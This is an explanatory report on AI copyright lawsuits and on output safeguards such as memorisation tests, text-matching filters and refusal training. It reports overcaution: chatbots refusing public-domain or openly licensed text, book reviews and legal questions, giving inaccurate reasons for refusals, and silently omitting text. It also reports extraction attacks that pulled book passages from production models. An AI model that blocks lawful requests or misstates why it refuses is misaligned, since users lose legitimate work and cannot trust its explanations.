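The expert's count implies a rate of 1.2 copies per million conversations. If the sample was random, the true rate is likely between about 0.8 and 1.8, allowing for chance alone. At 1.2 per million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. If each came from a different registered article and the training was lawful, statutory damages for the copies would range from $900,000 to $180 million. Even the top of that range is far below the $8.1 billion minimum for unlawfully training on 10.8 million works.

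ChatGPT could copy fairly often when someone asks for an article and still have a low rate per conversation, because most people use it for other things, such as homework or recipes. If only 2,000 of the 20 million conversations had included a request for the text of a news article, 24 copies would mean that more than 1 percent of those requests succeeded. The count of 24 also leaves out close paraphrases. And because the conversations took place on the actual service, the rate reflects whatever safeguards OpenAI had at the time and doesn't measure how often a model without safeguards would copy.

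In July 2026 the news publishers also asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their material in training data and outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If the accusation about the tools is true, OpenAI could have measured the copying much earlier and perhaps used the same technology to block it.

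The news publishers' case on training doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT repeats an article. They argue that copying articles for training, or to supply a chatbot with material for its answers, serves the same purpose as the originals, which is to deliver news to readers. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) also reports their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles and that the companies' own experts admit the models didn't need news content to learn general language skills. The publishers reject the idea that leaving articles open on the web means they have silently agreed to the copying.

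OpenAI answers that the publishers confuse training with web browsing, the separate feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, in a brief supporting neither side, told Judge Stein that the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. If Judge Stein agreed, OpenAI could reduce its potential liability by limiting how much of a fetched page ChatGPT repeats, without changing the model's training.

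The US government also supports OpenAI. In September it told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Joshua Gans, the economist whose model of copyright and leakage appears earlier, made the same argument in a brief supporting fair use. On the other side, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argued that licences for AI training are already widely available and that unlicensed training damages the market for them. This harm would exist even if ChatGPT never repeated an article.

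### The studios and Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued that September. In their complaints, the studios compared official pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, Shrek and Superman with images Midjourney had generated. Many of the prompts named the character, but Warner also got images of well-known superheroes by asking for a "classic comic book superhero battle". Because that prompt named no character, it helps the studios argue that the service chose which ones to show.

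The studios alleged that Midjourney already had technology to block violent and sexual images and could have used similar measures for their characters. This allegation may be useful mainly for proving wilfulness, since the studios don't need it to prove direct infringement. For every 100 films or programmes at issue, a finding of wilful infringement would raise the maximum award from $3 million to $15 million.

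After *Cox*, a developer's failure to use a safeguard is weaker evidence of contributory infringement, because failing to prevent infringement doesn't by itself show intent to cause it. Midjourney has asked the court to narrow the case, citing *Cox*. The studios replied in August 2026 that Midjourney was misreading the decision, which they said still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. On this theory, Midjourney's advertising would matter more than the quality of its filters.

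Both sides are still gathering evidence. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a plan that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). Midjourney has in turn demanded that the studios disclose their own use of AI (Grant, *Midjourney strikes back*, 2026).

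### How outputs affect the fair use defence

Two rulings from June 2025 suggest that non-infringing outputs can help a developer defend its training. In one case, Anthropic had placed software between Claude and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them. The plaintiffs didn't allege that any had got through, and Judge Alsup said they would have had a different case if any had.

Authors also brought the other suit, *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta's Llama model produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors hadn't offered good evidence of harm to the market for their books.

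The music publishers stress this difference, saying that the courts in both earlier cases found no infringing output, whereas Claude printed their lyrics on request. Other developers will have a strong reason to filter if Judge Lee rejects fair use for training partly because of those outputs, and a weaker one if she accepts it despite them.

Keeping copyrighted text out of its outputs didn't protect ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine, from copyright liability. The search engine answered questions with passages from judicial opinions, which aren't under copyright. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos and framed the questions in them using thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points written by Westlaw's editors. ROSS's system didn't show users the headnotes or generate new text.

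On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that ROSS's training on Westlaw headnotes wasn't fair use. According to the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), ROSS had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's. The decision doesn't bind judges in New York or California, and OpenAI argues that its case is different.

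The trial judge in the ROSS case looked at how much of the protected material reached the public through the start-up's outputs and decided that the third fair use factor, the amount taken, favoured ROSS, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*. But he gave more weight to the purpose of the use and the harm to the market, which both counted against ROSS.

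A good filter can therefore strengthen a developer's position on the third factor and on one kind of market harm, the loss of customers who get a copy from the model instead of buying the original. It does little about the loss of fees that developers might have paid to train on the works, or about competition from new material that the model writes, which Judge Chhabria called market dilution. He thought dilution would often defeat fair use if plaintiffs could prove it. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, predicts that market impact will be the main issue in the next cases.

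### What a better safeguard would save

A better filter would save the most in direct damages if courts find that training is lawful but that developers are responsible for outputs, because the developer would then owe money only for the works its model reproduced. In the publishers' first suit, if a filter had reduced the number of songs Claude could reproduce from 499 to 50 before anyone obtained the lyrics, the maximum damages would have fallen from $74.9 million to $7.5 million. Acting quickly to stop further copies might also help the developer show that an infringement wasn't wilful, which would lower the maximum per song to $30,000.

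If training itself is unlawful, a filter has almost no effect on the number of awards. Nor would blocking outputs excuse an illegal download.

A filter could save a developer more by improving its chance of winning on fair use than by avoiding damages for verbatim copies. At the minimum of $750 per work, the claims against OpenAI would cost $8.1 billion if all 10.8 million works counted. A filter that made a developer in this position one percentage point less likely to lose on training would reduce its expected damages by $81 million. The 1,200 verbatim copies expected in a billion conversations would cost less than $1 million at the same rate.

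Nobody knows how much a filter improves a developer's odds in court, if at all. The effect probably depends on when the developer installs it, because a judge will look at what the models produced before the plaintiffs complained. A filter added later can still help with future models and may make a court less inclined to order further restrictions.

The market dilution theory limits how much output safeguards can reduce a developer's liability. If a court decided that training on lyrics was unlawful because the model writes songs that compete with the originals, a filter for copied lines wouldn't remove that liability. The developer could have the model refuse to write songs at all, but that would also block requests such as a new verse for a friend's birthday.

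## What safeguards can developers put on outputs, and what do they block by mistake?

A filter is useful only if the model can reproduce protected text. Researchers have measured this most carefully for books, and found that models have memorised a few famous titles almost completely and most others barely at all.

### How much have models memorised?

To test for memorisation, researchers usually give a language model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 words. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability of an exact continuation at thousands of points in each of 200 books, using 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in 1,000.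 For a novel published after the models were trained, the probability was below one in a quadrillion everywhere except in the copyright notice and some popular quotations, so chance can't explain the positive results.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the most. Only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from the book collection passed the test, but the model had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table covers three of the models and two books. It shows how much of each book was made up of 50-token pieces that a model had at least a 1 percent, or at least a 50 percent, chance of reproducing.

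| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% chance | *Harry Potter*, 50% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 1% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. J. K. Rowling would have had much stronger evidence of copying than he did.

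Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce less than 2 percent of most of the 200 books, but more than 10 percent of many others. The researchers picked half of the books by hand, including popular titles and works by people suing Meta, so the 200 aren't a representative sample.

Models may memorise popular books more easily because websites repeat parts of them. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that probably appeared elsewhere in Phi 4's training data.

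Estimates of memorisation depend heavily on how long a match must be to count. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that some models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that the paper counted matches of only five words, which can arise by chance, and collected them from output about 100 times the length of the book. In 24 of its 243 results, the paper reported that a model had memorised 20 to 51 percent of a book, even though no single answer contained more than 20 consecutive words from the relevant passage. Cooper accepts that the paper also found some long copies, the longest about 460 words. The dispute matters in court because people involved in copyright suits, or considering one, have asked Cooper about citing the paper.

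Determined users have obtained long passages from systems with safeguards too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed this for four commercial models, although most of the attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

Music models also repeat songs from their training data, according to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026). The makers of ACE-Step, one of these models, warn users about "unintentional copyright infringement".

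### How often do ordinary requests produce copies?

Even in ordinary use, chatbots produce some text that appears word for word online. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda, and compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, 7 to 15 percent of the output was in passages of at least 50 characters that matched the web text exactly.

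Almost every answer contained a 30-character match, but only about 2.5 percent contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent, or 100 answers per million, contained one of 1,000. Tutorials and encyclopedia entries had far more overlap than fiction.

People doing the same kinds of tasks copied less. The median human text had no 50-character match, although some film reviewers plagiarised so heavily that human reviews averaged more than 7 percent overlap.

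Many of the matches were stock phrases, so these aren't infringement rates. OpenAI's expert, who looked for long copies of works, reported a far lower rate of 1.2 per million conversations. The models in the study by Aerni and colleagues are also two years old. Telling the models to be creative reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional very long copies, so the researchers concluded that developers need stronger safeguards.

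### Changing the model

Before training, a developer can search its data for passages that appear many times and keep one copy of each, so that the model memorises less. But a famous chorus may appear in thousands of reviews and forum posts, surrounded by different text each time, and a search for duplicate pages would miss those copies. Removing duplicates also can't fix a model that is already trained. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, considers it impractical to retrain a model to remove memorised works in response to a stream of takedown requests.

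A developer can also train the model to refuse requests like "print the whole novel" by collecting sample requests, writing the answers it wants, and adjusting the model's parameters until refusals become likely. The model learns to refuse requests that resemble the examples, but it doesn't look up who owns a work. A request for a poem looks much the same whether the poet died in 1850 or is still alive, so the model may refuse to print a poem that is out of copyright.

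Standing instructions not to reproduce copyrighted text are cheaper but may do little. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), the longest passage the model copied in a test on New York Times articles was 542 characters, with or without such instructions. The test was harsh because the researchers had trained the model on those articles.

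### Screening prompts

A prompt screen compares each request with a list of names, titles or known text before the model generates anything. *Ghost in the Encoder* reports that the music service Suno has screened prompts for known lyrics. Screening is quick, but it blocks harmless questions about listed works and misses requests that mention nothing on the list, such as Warner's prompt for a superhero battle.

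### Matching text

To check the output itself, a developer can store every short run of words from a list of protected works and look for the same runs in each answer. Suppose the list includes this invented verse of 23 words:

*I left my coat in Hamburg and my good shoes on the train, / the porter wrote in April but he never wrote again.*

With a window of five words, the first stored run is "I left my coat in", the second is "left my coat in Hamburg", and so on, for 19 runs. If several consecutive runs match, the software joins them, so nine consecutive matches mean the answer has copied 5 + 9 − 1 = 13 words in a row. The filter blocks the answer if the longest copied passage reaches a threshold.

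| Answer | Longest copied run | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole verse | 23 words | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The verse with "the train" changed to "a train" | 11 words | Blocked | Blocked | Missed |
| A review quoting the first line | 13 words | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Allowed |
| An essay about a soldier that says "but he never wrote again" | 5 words | Wrongly blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
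| "My coat is still in Hamburg and my shoes are on a train; one letter came in April and no letter came again" | None of five words | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Any threshold that blocks the altered verse also blocks the review, because the review contains a longer run of copied text. The filter misses the last answer, a close paraphrase, at every threshold.

A lyrics filter that blocked only matches of 37 words or more, the length researchers use to show memorisation, would miss the 25-word chorus and the 15-word passage that the Munich court found unlawful in the ChatGPT case. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company chose 150 characters for the optional filter in Copilot, its programming assistant. That is roughly 25 words of English prose.

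Zhang and colleagues built a text-matching filter with windows of 25 characters and tested thresholds of 50 and 100. They stored the windows in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored window but occasionally matches one that was not stored. When their system found a long match, a second model rewrote the answer and the filter checked it again.

In the tests, the filter and rewriting reduced the share of answers containing a copied passage of more than 100 characters from about 20 percent without safeguards to almost zero. Among answers based on New York Times articles, 10.9 percent still had a match of more than 50 characters. Refusing to give those answers removed the remaining matches but lowered the average relevance score from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5.

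Some of the matches that remained after rewriting were harmless, such as the 62-character name "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which can't be reworded. Rewriting barely affected the model's answers to factual questions, which suggests that a filter can remove an article's wording without removing the facts it reports.

Vijayavallabh tested a filter that makes the model choose a different word whenever it is about to repeat a listed passage. With the filter, the share of listed text that a model reproduced fell from 42 percent to 2 percent. The filter didn't interfere with any of 850 ordinary prompts, so it probably affects fewer than 0.4 percent of such prompts. However, it doesn't protect unlisted works, and the test on ordinary prompts doesn't show how it would affect a reviewer who wants a quotation.

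Forcing a model to use another word can also make its output inaccurate. When *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a request for the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model invented details about the Dursleys' neighbours.

OpenAI appears to use a list too. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) tested its filter from the outside and found that it blocked some New York Times articles but not others. The filter could also block an article that a user had pasted in and asked the model to repeat. Someone checking a quotation from their own copy could be blocked in the same way.

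### Matching pictures and music

An image fingerprint is a short code based on a picture's pattern of light and dark. A resized or slightly cropped copy has a similar code, so software can treat two codes with few differences as a match. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

Matching an output's pattern against those of known images can catch a near-copy of a photograph. It doesn't work well for characters, because a new picture of Elsa in a new pose has a different pattern. To catch that picture, the developer needs software trained to recognise Elsa, which may also flag other blonde princesses in blue dresses.

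Audio fingerprints have a similar limit. They identify recordings by the timing and pitch of prominent sounds, but a music model usually makes a new recording. In GEMA's case against Suno, Suno had reproduced tunes, not copied sound files. To catch this, a filter must compare melodies, and it could block lawful songs by mistake because many have similar melodies.

### What a match can't show

A match shows that two pieces of text are the same, but not whether the copying is lawful. A filter could match a Victorian novel whose copyright has expired, or an article that the developer has a licence to use. Some books are in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another, so whether the copying is lawful can depend on where the user lives.

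Quotation is harder still. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) breaks the European exception for quotation into several questions:

- Does the text actually quote the work?
- Does the quotation have a legitimate purpose?
- Does it follow fair practice and credit the source?
- Is it necessary, and could it replace the original?
- Had the owner already made the work public?

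The length of the match helps answer only some of these questions. A developer could use another language model to answer the rest, as the researchers did, but this adds a step to every doubtful case, and the second model can also be wrong.

Microsoft sells companies that build services on language models a tool that checks outputs for text matching song lyrics, articles, recipes and selected web pages. According to an older version of its documentation, the tool allowed recipe content with little or no copyright protection, which was an attempt to reflect copyright law. Such an exception is easier to make for recipes than for parodies, because the developer can decide in advance which parts of a recipe to leave off the list of text to match.

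GitHub says Copilot compares suggested code with public code on GitHub and can show the programmer where a match came from and what licence may apply. The programmer can then decide whether to use the code. This suits software because many public projects allow copying under certain conditions. It is less useful for song lyrics because naming the song's owner doesn't undo the copy.

### What the safeguards cost

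| Safeguard | Cost for each request | Staff work | Lawful requests it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | None after training | Deciding how similar two passages must be | Almost none |
| Training to refuse | Almost none | Writing and checking examples | Anything that resembles a refused request |
| Prompt screen | Very little | Updating names and titles | Questions about listed works |
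| Text match | A fraction of a cent | Collecting texts and tracking their legal status | Quotations and long names |
| Text match with rewriting | At least one extra model run when text matches | The same, plus checks on quality | Requests that need exact wording |
| Image or audio fingerprint | One search per picture or song | Collecting reference files | Licensed copies and similar works |

Microsoft charges $0.38 to scan 1,000 records of up to 1,000 characters each, according to Turbo360, which sells software for managing cloud costs. A 3,000-character answer counts as three records, so checking a million of these answers would cost $1,140. That is close to the $1,000 price assumed for the moderate filter in the earlier chatbot example. A start-up can pay the same rate as a large customer, which greatly reduces the fixed costs that make filters expensive for small firms.

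A filter can also slow down the service. Chatbots normally display words as the model produces them, but a filter can't detect a 15-word copy until the model has produced all 15 words. The service must either hold back some text or withdraw words that the user has already read. The outside test of OpenAI's filter found that answers took longer when they triggered the filter. In the system built by Zhang and colleagues, a stricter threshold meant more rounds of rewriting.

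Someone also has to maintain the reference list. Microsoft warns that its index of protected code runs only to 6 April 2023, so the service can't flag code that appeared later. For books and songs, staff would have to add new releases, remove works when their copyright expires, and record each new licence.

Stronger guarantees cost far more. In one approach, a model trained only on openly licensed text writes several drafts, and the service chooses the best. Vijayavallabh shows that choosing from n drafts makes a protected passage at most n times as likely to appear as in a single draft. With 64 drafts, the chance of reproducing a typical 50-token passage is still only about one in 10⁶⁷.

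The largest safe model that passed the tests was far smaller than the leading commercial models. Writing 64 drafts also took about 22 times as much computing as a rival method, in which a stronger model influences the safe model's choice of each token. That method limits the stronger model's influence on each token, but these small influences add up over a long answer. At its designers' setting, its guarantee didn't rule out reproducing any of the 758 protected passages Vijayavallabh tested.

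The cost of losing customers is harder to measure. GitHub said in 2022 that blocking matches didn't suit every use, and it hasn't extended blocking to all its products. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explained that the agent, which writes code without supervision, would highlight matching code in a log even if the customer had chosen to block it. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1 percent of Copilot's suggestions.

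### What chatbots refuse by mistake

Liu and colleagues asked models for 100 well-known poems and 100 popular books that were out of copyright in most countries, and for 50 copyrighted books. They used two types of prompt for each text, and the table gives the combined refusal rates.

| Model | Public-domain poems refused | Public-domain books refused | Copyrighted books refused |
|---|---|---|---|
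| Claude 3 Haiku | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 4% | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for public-domain books exactly as often as requests for copyrighted ones. For example, it refused a request for Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, and labeled the book as copyrighted. Gemini did worse, refusing some requests for public-domain books and none for copyrighted ones. GPT-4o was best at telling the two groups apart, which suggests that a developer can refuse many requests for copyrighted books without refusing many for public-domain ones.

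All four models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current chatbots. The problem still appeared in a later audit, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). When asked to repeat text from Wikipedia, which anyone may copy under an open licence, OpenAI's GPT models sometimes refused on copyright grounds.

The same audit gives reason to doubt the explanations in models' refusals. Refusals from the GPT models sometimes cited the length of a passage, yet the models repeated many longer ones. Some refusals cited the date of an event, although the models handled other recent events without objection. Users therefore can't rely on the stated reason to tell whether a contested political subject caused the refusal.

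Researchers have tested quotation, parody and criticism much less than public-domain texts, partly because someone first has to decide which requests are lawful. But Aerni and colleagues noticed that models sometimes declined to write a book review because of copyright concerns, although a review normally needs few of the author's words and sometimes none.

Questions about the law can also lead to refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes French-language tests that included a question about how people use gaps in intellectual property law to justify using protected works without penalty. The model's response was that it couldn't give legal advice and that the user should ask for permission. A law student or documentary maker might have a good reason to ask the same question.

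General tests of over-refusal have become easier for newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models thousands of harmless prompts from public tests and found that the older tests were close to saturated, leaving little room for improvement. But these tests mostly measure whether a model mistakes an innocent request, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, for a dangerous one, so a model could pass them and still refuse to quote a poem.

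Models also rarely refused when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks instead of just answering questions. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), 11 models completed more than 98 percent of their tasks. The completion rate doesn't show whether they respected copyright, which the researchers measured separately. People given the same kinds of task broke copyright rules 33 to 40 percent of the time under neutral instructions, but no more than 6.6 percent of the time when the instructions mentioned intellectual property. For people, a reminder may prevent a lot of copying without blocking the task.

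### Refusals leave fewer traces than removals

When a platform removes a video, the uploader usually gets a notice and a way to object, and in the EU the removal also enters a public database. A user whose chatbot refuses to provide a quotation usually gets none of these. No copyright owner has complained about that particular request, and there is no uploaded file to restore.

Users may not know that a safeguard has affected the answer. The two models in the French tests gave a reason every time they refused, but the 2025 audit found that some models failed to repeat the text they were given without saying that they had refused. If a model shortens a quotation or replaces it with a summary, the user may think that this was all it could find.

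Anyone can test a refusal again by resending the prompt, whereas researchers often can't inspect a removed video. An auditor could ask several chatbots for the same 500 lawful quotations every month and publish the results. The auditor would have to repeat each request, because a model can answer differently each time, and developers can change a model or filter between tests.

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, such as one for a quotation, the user's quickest remedy is to rephrase the request or try another chatbot. The developer doesn't normally pay even the small appeal fees that platforms pay under the Digital Services Act.

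## Have developers added safeguards after legal threats?

Several developers have tightened their safeguards within days or weeks of a legal threat. A lawsuit could easily have this effect, because a developer loses little when its chatbot wrongly refuses a request. But at least one well-known filter was added before the related lawsuit, and some developers did little, or even loosened their rules, while a suit was pending.

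| Developer and product | Exposure | Threat | Change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Copilot | Claims over copied code | Suit, November 2022 | Optional filter, June 2022; list of matching sources, from August 2023 | Public criticism, customer demand |
| Anthropic, Claude | Up to $150,000 per song | Suit, October 2023 | Binding agreement to keep lyric guardrails, January 2025 | The guardrails already existed |
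| Udio, music generator | Up to $150,000 per song | Suit, June 2024 | No downloads and more filtering, from October 2025 | Licence deals |
| Character.AI | Damages for deaths and injuries | Suits, from October 2024 | New warnings the same week; no open-ended chats for minors, from November 2025 | Press, regulators, a new state law |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Damages for deaths | Suit, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | Press, regulators |
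| OpenAI, Sora 2 | Up to $150,000 per work | Studios' objections, autumn 2025 | Promise to use characters only with permission, October 2025 | Hopes of licence deals |
| xAI, Grok | Fines, bans and private suits | Investigations, January 2026 | Limits on editing pictures of real people, the same month | Press, public anger |

### Claude and song lyrics

Anthropic's lyric guardrails have the best-documented history, because a court approved an agreement about them. A month after the music publishers sued in October 2023, they asked for a preliminary injunction that would have required Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails and stop training new models on their lyrics until the case ended. The case moved from Tennessee to California before any judge ruled on the request, and Judge Lee didn't hear arguments until November 2024. She strongly recommended a deal on the guardrails, according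 to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation* (2024). The parties signed one on 30 December, and she approved it three days later.

The terms appear in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Proposed Order* (2025):

- Anthropic must keep the guardrails on its current models and apply similar ones to new models and products.
- It can change the guardrails if this doesn't make them materially less effective.
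- The publishers can report a failure in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and explain when and how it will fix the problem, or say clearly that it won't.
- The publishers can take any failure to the judge.

Anthropic admitted no fault, and the agreement sets no limit on how many lyrics may get through. Since the publishers had asked only for guardrails that already existed, the deal probably did more to keep existing safeguards in place than to add new ones. That still matters because developers often replace their models and could drop a safeguard each time. In March 2025, Judge Lee refused the other half of the requested injunction, which concerned training, because money could compensate for any harm, Music Business Worldwide reported.

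The publishers now say Anthropic added the guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors, while Anthropic says it had long used them and later strengthened them. In 2025, however, the publishers argued that Anthropic had developed guardrails before the suit, according to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*.

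In 2025 the publishers were trying to prove that Anthropic knew about infringement, and early guardrails supported that claim. By the spring of 2026 they had dropped the claims that depended on knowledge, and late guardrails made Anthropic look careless. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic began with a general rule against copying and added better lyric filters after the suit.

Anthropic had some reason to expect requests for lyrics before October 2023. The publishers claim that the word "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records of prompts and outputs in the nine days before the suit, according to Complete Music Update's *Guardrails aren't proof of infringement says Anthropic* (2025). Many of those records may involve people writing their own songs, so the figure doesn't measure infringement.

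Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the clearest evidence of a legal motive. He testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because doing so is against the law, according to a passage quoted in Concord Music Group's motion. This suggests that copyright law influenced the company's policy, but it doesn't show how much the publishers' lawsuit added to that influence, since the law already existed when they sued.

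The guardrails also helped Anthropic when Judge Alsup ruled on training in June 2025. Ritti (2025), in *Claude 'guardrails' spare Anthropic from thornier inquiry in US copyright case*, notes that a US Copyright Office report had treated guardrails as an important distinction in May.

### The September 2026 instructions

Anthropic publishes the core standing instructions for its Claude apps. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 included a long new section on copyright. They tell Claude not to reproduce any part of a song, poem, book or article, except lyrics and poems first published before 1929. After refusing a request, Claude should also refuse narrower versions of it for the rest of the conversation.

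Willison, a programmer who tracks these instructions, doubted that the timing was a coincidence. Days earlier, news had broken that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over what they said were thousands, if not tens of thousands, of songs. If the suit covers 10,000 songs, the maximum statutory damages are $1.5 billion. In *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, Hong (2026) reported for Fortune that the two publishers say Anthropic's earlier $1.5 billion settlement with authors was too small to deter a company seeking a $2 trillion valuation. But that settlement was over pirated books, so it provides little evidence about whether damages for outputs would deter copying.

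Anthropic introduced the new section with a new model, so it may have planned the section before the suit. The rule on lyrics also wasn't entirely new, since leaked instructions for Claude's web search already banned reproducing lyrics in May 2025. Willison points out that Anthropic doesn't publish everything Claude receives. A rule missing from an old published prompt may therefore have been in the unpublished material.

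The instructions also ban drawing any known character, a rule unrelated to a suit over songs. Willison suggests that Claude may have become good enough at drawing with code for the rule to matter. The studios' suits against Midjourney are another possible reason.

These rules block some lawful requests. By 2026, US copyright had expired on works published through 1930, so the cut-off excludes two years of public-domain works, including "Georgia on My Mind". The exception doesn't mention old books. Under the rules, Claude should also refuse when someone pastes in lines one at a time and says the song is their own, which could turn away a real songwriter who wants help with a verse.

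In one example in the instructions, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. A banner for one child's party would do Sonic's owner little harm and might well be fair use.

### Copilot's filter

GitHub released Copilot's filter for matching code before anyone sued. Since 2021, programmers had complained about finding their own code in Copilot's suggestions. GitHub says it introduced the optional filter in June 2022. Several anonymous programmers filed a class action on 3 November that year, according to the law firm Finnegan.

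In their own complaint, the programmers date the filter to July and say it was a response to public criticism. They also call it "essentially worthless" because it lets through suggestions with small changes (HackerNoon, *DOE vs. Github (amended complaint)*, 2023).

The next change is harder to separate from the suit. In mid-October 2022 Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer, announced that he was investigating a possible case. On 1 November, two days before the filing, GitHub said it would start showing programmers where matching code came from. When it released a test version the following August, GitHub (2023) said that many developers had asked for the feature. That is plausible, since companies that sell software need to know which licences cover their code.

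According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, the plaintiffs estimated more than $9 billion in statutory damages, based on $2,500 per violation and three violations for each of 1.2 million users. These damages were for removing authors' names and licence terms from code, which is a separate claim from copying the code.

Courts have since rejected that claim. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that Copilot creates new works that never contained this information, rather than removing it from an existing copy (Miller, 2026). GitHub still offers the filter, which suggests that customers value it for other reasons. Earlier, after a judge dismissed some claims in 2023, the plaintiffs had built their revised argument around the filter, according to *Judge dismisses key arguments in AI copyright lawsuit*.

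### Characters and music

OpenAI changed its policy on famous characters even faster, and without being sued. It released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Before the launch, it had told studios and agencies that their characters could appear unless the owner opted out. Users quickly filled the app with videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to people's faces.

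Hollywood's trade association publicly demanded action on 6 October, after Altman's announcement, though studios may have complained privately before then. OpenAI could also see the lawsuit Disney and Universal had filed against Midjourney in June. But Altman said in his announcement that OpenAI wanted to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters in videos, and it would have struggled to sign them up while offering their characters for free. In December Disney announced a plan to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Some of Sora's users complained that the new restrictions blocked too much.

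A letter from a rights owner can also prompt a developer to act. Disney wrote to Character.AI in September 2025 about chatbots that users had modelled on its characters, and the company removed many of them within weeks. Character.AI responded much as an ordinary host would to a takedown notice, since each chatbot was a separate item that it could delete.

The music generators took much longer to add safeguards. The three major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Udio settled with Universal 16 months later and immediately stopped customers from downloading their songs, including songs that copied nobody. Udio and Universal called the result a "walled garden", in which people can play with music on the service but can't take it elsewhere. Udio also added fingerprinting and filters. After protests, it gave customers 48 hours to download their existing songs.

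Suno settled with Warner in November 2025. It agreed to replace its models with licensed ones, limit downloads for paid accounts, and allow none for free accounts. Replacing the models and restricting downloads probably cost far more than adding a filter would have. But the deal also gave Suno music to train on, so the threat of damages doesn't fully explain these changes.

### Suits over harm to minors

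Copyright owners mostly want money or control. Parents suing over chatbots say that a product contributed to a child's death or injury, and the public pressure in their cases is much greater.

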